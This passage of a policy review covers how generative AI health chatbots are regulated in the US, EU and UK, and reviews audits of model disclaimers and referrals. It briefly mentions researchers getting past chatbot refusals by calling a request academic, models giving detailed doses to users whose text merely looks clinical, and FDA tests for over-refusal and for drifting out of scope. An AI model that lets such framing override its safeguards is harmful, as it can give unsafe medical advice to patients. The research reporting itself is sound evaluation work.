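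The disagreement continued in comments after the meeting. AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, argued that the FDA already had enough powers before and after a product reaches the market. The American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways for the new technology (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

At its November 2025 meeting on mental health, the committee considered the hypothetical prescription chatbot described earlier. Experts also worried about products that no regulator had reviewed. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University told the committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, according to MedTech Dive.

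### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with questions for the public. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy, and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches in it.

The FDA proposes to judge risk on two axes. The first is what the software does, for which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels: giving information without directing the user, directing an action, taking an action under a health professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The second is the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Lenz compares these axes to the usual method of assessing device risk, which considers how likely harm is and how bad it would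 be.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples of low and high risk. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low risk, while advice about whether chest pain needs emergency care or how to adjust long-acting insulin is high risk, even though the software only gives advice in each case. Among autonomous systems, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection is lower risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

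The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that, according to the FDA, adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an output less directive if it otherwise directs an action. For example, "Increase your insulin by two units tonight, and talk to your doctor" is still an instruction to take more insulin. Avoiding words such as "should" or "recommend" may not help either, because an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal.

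Innolitics reports that the FDA would also assess realistic conversations from beginning to end, because a chat can start with general facts about insulin and end with advice on a dose. One of the ten proposed test areas covers whether a system stays within its scope when users try to push it out through trick prompts, emotional manipulation or gradual drift. Refusing too much would also count as a failure. These tests would check whether the product keeps to its stated role, which an intended-use statement cannot do.

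An AI care system can leave sick people at home by failing to advise them to seek care. It can also send people to hospital unnecessarily, which causes anxiety and uses up resources. Based on habituation research, users who repeatedly get unnecessary advice may also start to ignore it.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the two axes in the FDA's paper do not show whether a particular function is a device. The agency acknowledges that some or all of the generative AI functions now used in healthcare may lie outside its focus, but does not say which. It also does not explain how positions on the axes relate to Classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each position would require.

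Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, advises makers that their intended-use sentence "now has to say" how independently the software acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. "Has to" is too strong, since the paper imposes no requirements. The advice is still sensible, because a reader learns much more from "suggests insulin doses for a nurse to approve" than from "supports diabetes care".

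### Objections and developments since the deadline

Comments on the FDA's framework closed on October 19, 2026. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce agrees that a disclaimer does not make an output less directive. But it objects that the FDA gives makers no positive criteria for placing a product on either axis, so two companies might describe similar devices differently. It asks the agency to provide worked examples and to decide whether each function is a device before assessing its risk. It also fears that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design with the categories in mind instead of the actual danger.

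The request for examples is reasonable, and patients would benefit too if makers described similar products in similar terms. The Chamber has a weaker case when it asks the FDA not to presume that patient-facing software carries more risk. It rightly distinguishes a tool that gathers information for a future appointment from one that recommends an immediate change in medication, but the FDA is concerned because patients often cannot check an output. A doctor might spot an absurd insulin dose that a newly diagnosed patient would take.

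Provider organisations want technology companies to be held accountable for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because makers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). If the FDA agreed, a company would find it harder to use a disclaimer to make doctors responsible for all the checking.

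By November the agency had received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. It has promised further guidance, but that may take a long time. Covington notes that key guidance documents came years after a 2019 discussion paper on AI devices.

Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI devices. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared a product with a language model function, from the company UpDoc, in December 2025. Both may be right, because the FDA's 2024 definition covers only devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or function, and Innolitics describes the UpDoc product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

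### The source-attributes rule for health records

Doctors also use predictive tools that the FDA does not regulate, many of them inside electronic health records. According to a white paper by AdvaMed (2025), another federal body, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, governs these "decision support interventions".

In late 2023, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology completed a rule requiring companies with certified health-record software to give users information about each predictive tool they supply as part of that software. The requirement took effect in January 2025 and covers 31 items, called source attributes. These include the tool's intended use, patients and users, and its intended role in decisions, such as informing a clinician's judgement or replacing it. Companies must also describe known risks and limitations,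 and the tasks, situations and populations for which users should be cautious.

This requirement comes closer than any other federal requirement to prescribing an intended-use statement for AI, but its reach is limited. The information goes to the hospitals and clinicians who use the software, so a patient may never see it, even if the software used their record to calculate a risk score. Clinicians can also open the record every day without looking at the attributes.

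In December 2025 the office proposed removing the source attributes as part of a wider cut in its certification requirements. The requirement stood at least until the comment period closed in late February 2026, and the office can remove it only by issuing a final rule. A hospital that relies on the attributes should check whether the office has issued one.

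## Rules in Europe, Britain and the US states, and professional guidance

A company that sells a medical device in the European Union usually has to supply an intended-use statement with it, whether or not the device uses AI. The duty comes from *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation. It has applied since May 2021, although makers of some older devices have longer to comply. In the United States, the FDA's most detailed advice on labelling AI devices is still a draft.

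### European device law

Under the regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. The intended purpose is the use the maker describes on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in the clinical evaluation, which is the maker's analysis of the evidence for the device. US law also takes advertising into account.

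The instructions have to cover:

- the intended purpose, with indications, contraindications, target patients and intended users
- how well the device performs
- remaining risks and side effects
- warnings, precautions and limits on use
- for devices that lay people use, when to consult a health professional

The invented statement for the low-mood chatbot meets most of these requirements. It still needs a notice asking users to report serious incidents to the maker and the national authority, and performance figures, such as how often the chatbot misses signs that a user is getting worse.

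If a device is intended for lay people, the information must be easy for them "to understand and apply", and the maker must document how it met this requirement. Testing the text on likely users would be an obvious way to do so, but the regulation does not require it. Makers of devices in the two lowest risk classes, I and IIa, may leave out the instructions if people can use the device safely without them. That would be hard to argue for a chatbot that is unsuitable for people with psychosis, because users would need the instructions to find that out.

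Article 7, on claims, prohibits misleading users or patients about a device's purpose, safety or performance. The ban covers names, trademarks and pictures as well as text, and includes leaving out a likely risk. A device called "AI Psychologist" could break this rule even if its instructions explained that it only taught breathing exercises. The article applies only to medical devices, so if the same chatbot counted as a wellness product, a user who felt misled would have to rely on general consumer law.

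### The AI Act and its new timetable

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI medical devices that an independent body must assess before sale, which means those in class IIa and above.

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's text of the act as at 27 July 2026, requires makers to supply clear instructions to "deployers", meaning the organisations and professionals that use a system in their work. Device law already requires some of the content, such as the intended purpose, but Article 13 goes further. The maker must give the accuracy found in testing and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, it must also report how the system performs for specific groups of people. The instructions must cover risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and explain how humans can oversee the system.

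The part of Article 13 about misuse is valuable because the maker of a therapy chatbot for adults can foresee that teenagers will open it. But Article 13 would require the maker to give the warning to a clinic that offered the chatbot, not to a teenager at home, who is not a deployer. The teenager would depend on the clinic to pass the warning on or on the instructions that device law requires.

Makers of AI medical devices do not have to follow Article 13 yet. They would have had to comply from August 2027, but in July 2026 lawmakers postponed the date through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. The new dates are:

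- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the act lists directly, which include triage of emergency patients
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its maker later changes the design significantly. A company could launch a chatbot in July 2028 and avoid Article 13 for years, although frequent updates to the underlying model might end the exemption. Makers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

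Device makers had hoped for more than a delay. Their industry body, MedTech Europe, wanted them to deal with AI requirements through device law alone, and it complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI won an exemption from the high-risk requirements but medical devices did not. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, also considers the matter settled. It could still change, because the Omnibus allows the Commission to limit duties that device law already covers equally well, and the European Commission (2025) has proposed revising both the device regulations and the AI Act's list of product laws.

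According to the European Commission, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies since 2 August 2026 to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. This applies to wellness chatbots as well as medical devices, but the notice does not have to say whom the system suits.

### What the British regulator counts as too vague

Northern Ireland follows the EU's Medical Device Regulation, while Great Britain still uses the older UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The MHRA's 2023 guidance on intended purpose helps makers comply with the 2002 regulations. The guidance is not law, but the MHRA warns that an inadequate intended purpose may be a serious failure to meet the legal requirements.

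The MHRA considers an intended purpose vague if the maker:

- does not specify reasonable indications or contraindications
- does not explain how the output should influence a clinical decision
- names several kinds of user without explaining how their use would differ

The first draft for the hypothetical eye program had some of these faults. It left open whether an optometrist would use the program to refer patients or a hospital specialist would use it to choose treatment. The MHRA treats these as separate uses that need separate evidence, because the equipment, training and consequences differ.

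The MHRA's general test is whether the maker could check the claim in a trial. "Reduces PHQ-9 scores in adults with mild depression over six weeks" passes, but "Helps you on your mental health journey" fails because nobody could say what result would prove it wrong. The MHRA advises makers who are in doubt to be more specific, and to add further uses later if they gather the evidence.

A precise statement of purpose can also cause problems. The MHRA describes a product called patient triage that combines a sepsis warning with a prediction of cardiac arrest. Each part has a clear purpose, but no single trial could test the combination. Makers can add functions until the original statement no longer fits, which the MHRA calls function creep. The AI features added to Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot, are an example.

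In another of the MHRA's examples, a maker offers software that helps family doctors find gall bladder cancer in adults aged 18 to 70. The statement is specific, but the evidence does not support it. Specialists at a single hospital recorded all the ultrasound images, and the patients were aged 43 to 79 and more than 80% women. The maker has to spend two years testing the software with family doctors and change the age range to 45 to 75. The revised statement still covers men, although the original data included few, so even the regulator's model answer may make readers too confident.

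Patients may never see a device's intended purpose statement. The NHS's *Writing the intended purpose statement for software medical devices* explains that the statement is part of the technical documentation, which some makers submit to an independent body for approval. The MHRA encourages makers to publish the statement but does not require them to. Patients have to rely on the labelling, which should match the statement but need not repeat its wording.

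### British rules for mental health products

The MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology*, last updated in July 2026, applies the same ideas to mental health apps. A product is a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does enough with the user's data. Most of the guidance on purpose is about the difference between well-being and illness, which the MHRA illustrates with short claims.

| What the maker claims | Medical purpose? |
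|---|---|
| Helps with poor sleep, only at a level below any diagnosable condition | No |
| Helps with poor sleep, which may be part of insomnia or depression | Yes |
| Improves sleep and can prevent depression and anxiety | Yes |
| Reduces stress for people with epilepsy | Yes, because the users have a diagnosed condition |
| "Well-being" on the website, but lower risk of depression on social media | Yes, by implication |

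The MHRA also considers how an app is used after it is sold. If family doctors regularly recommend a well-being app to patients with moderate depression, its maker should either treat the app as a device or make sure that doctors stop recommending it. This is stricter than the US rule on a maker's knowledge of new uses. It may be too demanding, since a small company has little control over what doctors recommend.

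Another sign of a medical purpose is that an app includes a depression or anxiety questionnaire and lets people continue whatever their score. A maker that wants its app to count as a well-being product therefore has a reason to turn away people with high scores. Doing so is close to the screening Luxton proposed, and it protects users who would not read a disclaimer.

The second condition, which the MHRA calls functionality, separates AI products from digital books. An app that shows fixed lessons about depression has a medical purpose but low functionality, so it is not a device. A chatbot that uses AI to give the same lessons is a device because its functionality is high. The low-mood chatbot would probably be a device too, because its users are in therapy and some may have a diagnosable condition.

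If a chatbot counts as a medical device, its maker might face different checks in different parts of the United Kingdom. In Great Britain, a chatbot that only taught exercises could fall into class I, where makers certify their own products. If it also gave users a likely diagnosis, it could be in class IIa and need outside approval. Under the EU rules that apply in Northern Ireland, almost all mental health software that counts as a device is in class IIa or above. App stores generally treat the United Kingdom as one market, so a maker that sells through them has to satisfy both sets of rules.

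The MHRA suggests that makers check whether typical users understand the product's intended purpose and monitor how people actually use it. It requires user studies in one case, when a maker wants the software's calculation to count as "easily verifiable" and so to have low functionality. An example is an app that adds up the answers to the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. The studies must show that a typical user understands the tool's purpose and limits and can spot a wrong score without a calculator. Participants must represent the intended users, and makers should consider disability, language and whether people will use the tool under time pressure.

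This comprehension test is good, but it applies to the wrong products. A maker must pass it to keep a simple questionnaire outside device law. Products that use AI cannot qualify for that category, so makers of AI chatbots never have to pass it. Device regulation still requires chatbot makers to do usability testing, but the guidance does not set them an equally explicit test of whether users know who the product is for.

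### State laws that require a notice

US states have mostly regulated health chatbots through consumer protection and professional licensing laws. Some of these laws require a company or clinic to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Others ban AI from certain roles in care, even if people are told about it.

California's AB 3030, a notice law for healthcare providers, took effect on January 1, 2025. ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers' AI-Generated Patient Communications* explains that it covers health facilities, clinics and physician practices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical information. Each message must disclose that AI generated it and tell the patient how to reach a human. Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024) adds that the notice goes at the beginning of an email and stays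 on display throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments or bills need no notice, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024). The state's medical boards can act against physicians who break the law.

A practice can also leave out the notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. In effect, the notice marks messages that no professional checked. Knowing this can help a patient decide whether to rely on advice about a test result, but the law does not require the clinic to explain it. Patients may come to ignore the permanent notice in a chat, but instructions for reaching a human remain useful to anyone who looks for them.

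Utah's law on mental health chatbots, HB 452, took effect in May 2025. It covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like those with a therapist, if the company presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or a reasonable person would believe that it can. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI and not a human before a person first uses it, when they return after more than seven days, and whenever they ask. People are more likely to notice disclosures at these times than a line of text that never changes.

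The same law gives companies a reason to write something closer to an intended-use statement. A company accused of practising therapy without a licence has a defence if it has filed a written policy with the state and followed it. The policy must set out the chatbot's intended purposes, abilities and limitations, how licensed therapists take part in its development, and how the company tests it for risks to users. But the notice to users need only disclose that the chatbot is AI, so it can leave out the most useful information.

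Two further notice laws took effect on January 1, 2026. Texas requires healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in a service or treatment, normally by the day the service or treatment begins. California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must warn that such chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors. This warning is one of the few state requirements to mention who should not use a product, but it is too vague for parents to tell which minors are at risk.

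### State laws that restrict claims or forbid a role

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in force since January 2026, prohibits developers and deployers of AI products from using words in their advertising or functions that suggest a licensed human is providing the care. A company whose chatbot introduces itself as a registered nurse has broken the law, even if its website describes the product correctly. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so repeating a false title to thousands of users could become expensive. Licensing boards can also ask a court to stop the violations.

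AB 489 applies to a "term, letter, or phrase", so it is narrower than the European ban on misleading claims. A picture of a woman in a white coat, for example, might not break it. The law also lets a company offer AI therapy if it is honest about who or what is giving the advice.

Illinois went further in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Only licensed professionals may provide or advertise therapy there, and the act applies to therapy through AI. A therapist may use AI for paperwork and some supporting tasks but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. If the therapist uses AI on a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive a written explanation and give consent. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

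Nevada's AB 406, which took effect in July 2025, forbids companies from suggesting that their AI can provide professional mental or behavioural healthcare. It also forbids them from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do work that would count as such care if a person did it. Penalties can reach $15,000. The words "specifically programmed" probably exclude general-purpose assistants from the second ban, although many people discuss their mental health with them.

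If the maker of the low-mood chatbot advertised it as therapy, the chatbot could operate in Utah with the required notices. In Illinois and Nevada, the maker would break the law even if every user had read and understood a perfect intended-use statement. The main advantage of banning a role is that the ban does not depend on users noticing, understanding or acting on anything. But it would also take the chatbot away from people it suited, some of whom might turn to a general-purpose assistant that does not explain its limits.

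What a ban covers also depends on its definitions. Illinois exempts self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy, so a company can change "therapy" to "wellness" and leave the software much as it was. Users then get a vaguer description of the same product. Nevada's rule is harder to avoid this way because it covers what a company programmed the system to do as well as what the company calls it.

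A California bill, AB 1979, shows how difficult it is to separate AI that informs clinical decisions from AI that replaces them. Its July 2026 version would prohibit health facilities and practices from letting AI independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence. It would also require them to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals can exercise their own judgement when using AI advice. Lawmakers removed an earlier clause against basing a clinical decision solely on the software's output. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), opponents still argued that the bill failed to make this distinction.

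AB 1979's author cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model. This is evidence of over-reliance among professionals, and it suggests that keeping a clinician formally in charge may not be enough. The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 15 in May and was before a Senate committee in July. A separate bill, SB 903, dealt only with psychotherapy and would allow some professional use of AI with the client's consent. Providers in California should check whether either bill became law.

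### Guidance from WHO and the American Psychological Association

International and professional bodies have given broader, non-binding advice. In January 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multi-modal models, which can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images, and produce varied output. The WHO recommended that developers design these models for well-defined tasks, with the accuracy and reliability those tasks need. It also recommended that governments require independent audits after a model's release, with the results published and broken down by type of user, such as by age or disability.

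The first recommendation would make an intended-use statement much easier to write, but it conflicts with how companies sell general-purpose assistants. The second could supply evidence about groups that nobody tested before release, which the statement often lacks. For example, an audit might show that a symptom checker gives worse advice to people over 80, and the maker could then exclude them from the intended use or fix the fault.

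The American Psychological Association (APA) warned the public in a November 2025 health advisory not to rely on generative AI chatbots and wellness apps for psychotherapy or psychological treatment. It also called for special protection for children, teenagers and other vulnerable people, and it supports laws against chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

The APA's warning is clearer about the role of these products than "not medical advice" is. However, it covers a whole class of products, so people cannot use it to judge whether a particular app suits their age or condition. They also need to see it before they open the app, and someone looking for help at night is unlikely to consult a professional association first.

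### Who receives what information

| Rule | Who receives the information | What they learn | When | Test of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Users, including lay people | Purpose, suitable patients, contraindications, performance, risks | With the device; in force | None prescribed, though the maker must document that lay users will find the text easy |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers, such as clinics | Purpose, accuracy, foreseeable misuse, human oversight | With the system; from August 2028 for AI medical devices | None prescribed |
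| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Anyone who interacts with the AI | That it is AI | By the first interaction; since August 2026 | None |
| MHRA guidance | The regulator, and users through the labelling | Purpose, patients, users, setting | Before sale; current guidance | Suggested for mental health products; a condition only for "easily verifiable" calculations |
| California AB 3030 | Patients | That AI wrote the message, and how to reach a human | In each message; since January 2025 | None |
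| California AB 489 | Nobody; it bans false signs of a licence | – | Since January 2026 | None |
| California SB 243 | Users of companion chatbots | That it is AI, if they might be misled; that it may not suit some minors | Since January 2026 | None |
| Texas | Patients | That the provider uses AI | Usually by the first day of treatment; since January 2026 | None |
| Utah HB 452 | Users of mental health chatbots | That it is AI and not a human | Before first use, after a week away, and on request; since May 2025 | None |
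| Illinois | Clients whose therapist uses AI on recorded sessions | That the therapist uses AI, and why | Before the client consents; since August 2025 | None |
| Nevada AB 406 | Nobody; it bans the claim and the role | – | Since July 2025 | None |

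## Audits of what deployed systems tell users

Few of these rules cover what a general-purpose assistant writes when someone asks it about a symptom, so the company behind it largely decides whether the answer mentions the assistant's limits. The share of answers that do ranges from about 1% to 97% across studies, mostly because researchers counted different things.

### Disclaimers in models from 2022 to 2025

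The lowest figure comes from Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They collected 500 medical questions of the kind people type into search engines and symptom checkers, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. They added 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images, each with a question such as "What does my mammogram mean?" Between February and April 2025, they tested each item three times on models released from 2022 onwards.

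An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count.

By this measure, disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of text answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models. The researchers fitted a line to these four points and estimated a fall of about eight percentage points a year. The decline was probably less steady. Only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, represents 2022, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, with disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, accounts for most of the 2024 average. If the nine 2024 models count equally, the other eight averaged little more than 1%, so most companies' models had nearly stopped giving disclaimers by then.

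For images, the reported disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 models to 1.05% in 2025 models, but the second figure does not fit the rates the paper gives for individual models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 produced no disclaimers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost none, but Gemini 2.0 Flash produced them in 68.8% of answers about chest X-rays and just over a quarter of answers about mammograms and skin. Weighting the four models equally gives an average of about 10%, which is about half the 2023 rate.

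Disclaimers were also rare where a wrong answer could do harm quickly. Across all the models, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and 12.6% about mental health, but only 4.8% about emergencies and 2.5% about medicines. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines. The models handled images more sensibly, adding more disclaimers for high-risk images than for low-risk ones.

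Sharma and colleagues found that models that read images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, and they worry that users will overestimate such models. Release date could explain this pattern, because newer models tend to be more accurate. The companies have since released newer models, so the study is best read as a record of that period.

### Whether warnings rise with urgency

A study of real patients' questions gives a much more reassuring picture. Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, used 227 questions that people had sent to doctors on online consultation sites. A doctor and a psychologist judged 77 of them to be of low urgency, 110 intermediate and 40 high. In July 2025 four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3) answered every question, which gave 908 answers. Each answer received a score from 1 to 5:

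1. no disclaimer and no referral
2. a general disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor"
3. advice to see a professional if symptoms persist, get worse or change
4. advice to see a professional
5. advice to see a professional urgently

Scores rose with urgency in all four models. Some advice to see a professional appeared in 97% of answers. For three of the models, 88% to 89% of answers scored 4 or 5, compared with 74% for DeepSeek-V3.

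However, the urgent referrals often did not match the patients' level of urgency. GPT-4o gave only 23 urgent referrals, two of them to patients with low-urgency problems. At least 19 of the 40 high-urgency patients therefore got no urgent referral, although some of them may have needed a prompt appointment rather than an emergency department. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 87 urgent referrals. Nine went to low-urgency patients, and at least 38 must have gone to patients who the raters thought needed an ordinary outpatient visit. GPT-4o may have warned too few patients and Claude Sonnet 4 too many, even though both had the same median score of 4.

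These counts depend on scoring by GPT-4o, which also wrote a quarter of the answers. Its agreement with two doctors on a sample was moderate to substantial, but somewhat lower than the doctors' agreement with each other.

The results also don't show when an answer includes a disclaimer alongside a referral. An answer that contains both "I am not a doctor" and "see your GP" simply scores 4. Reis acknowledges this and explains that the study prioritized the quality of referrals over the adequacy of disclaimers.

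### Forty-one models in August 2026

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) recorded disclaimers and referrals separately. The researchers wrote 19 short case descriptions, ranging from first-episode schizophrenia to ordinary stress, each in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, and the person describing themselves. They paired each version with each of five questions, such as whether the model would recommend any medicines. They sent every combination three times to each of 41 models from eight developers, and used a language model to sort the 35,055 answers.

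Of these answers, 85% advised seeing a professional and 11% stated that the model was not a doctor or not qualified. Both were more common when a lay person asked the question.

| Who asks | Advice to see a professional | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Patient or caregiver | 95% | 14% |
| Clinician | 66% | 6% |

Referring clinicians to a professional less often makes sense, since they are professionals themselves. Giving them fewer disclaimers is harder to justify, because they can still rely too much on an answer. Part of the gap may come from how the questions were worded rather than who was asking, since the clinician's version always named the patient's disorder, while most of the lay versions only described symptoms.

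The substance of the advice also changed. Answers to clinicians that mentioned antipsychotics for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) gave a dose in 80 of 211 cases, compared with 4 of 82 for patients and caregivers. In effect, the same model treated clinicians as colleagues and gave everyone else cautious general information. Nothing in the test confirmed that the user was a clinician. A patient who copied the shorthand from their own medical notes might get the clinician's version, and Flathers and colleagues warn that guessing a person's background from their text is easy to exploit.

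Rates varied widely around the 11% average. Twenty-one of the 41 models gave disclaimers in fewer than 2% of answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus gave them in 91%. The researchers saw no clear pattern across model families or generations, but some developers' newer models gave far fewer. In answers to patients, the rate was 62% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and it fell from 27% to 1% between two versions of Moonshot's Kimi. Anthropic's rates were all 5% or less. A person who switches models, or whose app switches for them, may stop seeing a warning even though the new model is no better suited to them.

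Disclaimers also had little to do with whether a chatbot was suitable for the person. They appeared in 12.6% of answers about first-episode schizophrenia, 13.3% about chronic insomnia and 13.8% about major depression. An intended-use statement that reflected Luxton's concern about psychosis would include very different guidance for first-episode schizophrenia than for chronic insomnia.

The models could be specific about the limits of treatments. Of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) for generalised anxiety, 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that the drug should not be the first choice. The disclaimer "I am not a doctor" lacks that kind of detail. To be as specific about its own limits, a model would need facts from its maker, such as which patients the maker had tested it on and how often it had been wrong.

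### What counts as a disclaimer

A model can give few or no disclaimers and still usually refer people to a doctor. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers when answering the 500 medical questions used by Sharma and colleagues. A few months later, in the study by Reis, 89% of its answers advised seeing a professional, urgently or otherwise. In the 2026 audit, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna referred nearly every patient and caregiver to a professional but almost never said it was not one.

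In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten chatbots 25 questions about low back pain in November 2025. They found a disclaimer in 82.8% of text answers. Their example, "for reference only; please consult a professional doctor", both limits how the answer should be used and refers the user to a doctor. The rate was 28% when the chatbots interpreted scans, although that part of the test had only five cases.

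The table below applies the published definitions to four invented sentences.

| Sentence in an answer | Sharma and colleagues | Flathers and colleagues | Reis | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am an AI and not qualified to give medical advice." | Disclaimer | Disclaimer | Score of 2 | Probably a disclaimer |
| "See your doctor about this." | Not counted | Referral | Score of 4 | Probably a disclaimer |
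| "Go to the emergency department now." | Not counted | Referral | Score of 5 | Unclear |
| "This system has not been tested on teenagers." | Not counted | Probably not counted | Probably a score of 2 | Unclear |

The last sentence would be the most useful to a fifteen-year-old deciding whether to continue, but no study set out to count such sentences. A model could do well on all of these measures without ever telling users who it is suited to.

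Treating disclaimers and referrals separately is the better method because they serve different purposes, but referrals are harder to count. In a check of 200 answers from the 2026 audit, pairs of human coders agreed 93% of the time on whether an answer contained a disclaimer, but only 77% of the time on whether it advised seeing a professional. The human coders found such advice in 74% of those answers, and the language model found it in 85%. Some of the difficulty may arise because even a passing remark such as "your prescriber will monitor" counted as a referral.

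A referral is also less informative if nearly everyone gets one. In the same audit, 64% of answers about ordinary stress advised seeing a professional, compared with 95.5% of answers about OCD. The difference is in the right direction, but a stressed person given this advice can't tell whether it reflects their symptoms or the model's general tendency to refer people. The scale Reis used has an advantage here because it separates "see a doctor if this gets worse" from "go now".

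### What tests through a developer interface miss

The studies by Sharma and colleagues, Reis, and Flathers and colleagues all used an application programming interface (API), which lets software send text straight to a model. This makes it practical to collect thousands of answers under the same conditions, but bypasses the app most patients would use. Consumer apps add hidden instructions, safety filters, memory of earlier conversations and often web search. Companies also place reminders in these apps not to rely on them for medical decisions.

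A standing notice under the chat window would put a disclaimer on screen with every answer, including the 89% that had none in the 2026 audit. API figures therefore understate how often users have a disclaimer in front of them. They may be closer to how often users read one, because research on habituation has found that people pay less attention to notices that never change. API tests are also a fair guide to health apps that small companies build on these models without adding a statement of their own, since users of those apps see roughly what the researchers saw.

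Tests in ordinary chat sessions have produced some results very different from those of API tests. In early 2026, for *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kamgaing Wappi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) uploaded 15 hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy and asked questions a parent might ask. Disclaimers appeared in 96.9% of answers from GPT-4o, 76.8% from Gemini 1.5 Pro and 60.0% from Claude 3.5. In the API tests by Sharma and colleagues, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o gave no disclaimers for mammograms.

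The app may explain part of that gap, but the questions also differed. They concerned a disabled child and often surgery, which might prompt more caution. The definition was also looser, covering statements such as "I can't diagnose or recommend a specific surgery from an image alone", which a search for "I am an AI" could miss. Sharma and colleagues called for researchers to test the same prompts through both routes, which would show how much the app contributes.

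The hip study also shows that a disclaimer doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer is accurate. Claude described replacements of both hips in five images of children who had not had surgery. A parent could accept that the chatbot "can't diagnose" and still believe that the image showed an artificial joint.

Consumer apps can change within days. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* records 17 occasions in mid-2025 when a free chatbot refused to suggest a remedy and told the user to seek care. Ten came from one chatbot, mostly in two short bursts in June and August. Another chatbot answered a question about a cough on 8 August and refused the same question four days later. The researchers often got past a refusal by saying the request was academic. An audit of a consumer app therefore needs tests on different dates, and even an accurate result may soon be out of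 date.

Both kinds of test have mostly covered the first answer in a new conversation, so they cannot show whether a model repeats a disclaimer when the conversation turns to suicide or medication. After months of conversations, a user such as Jane may have forgotten a disclaimer in the first reply.

### What makers of authorised devices publish

Authorised medical devices should be easier to audit, because the FDA publishes a summary of each one with its intended use and some of the evidence. To judge whether that evidence covers the intended users, a reader needs to know both who the maker says the device is for and who took part in the tests.

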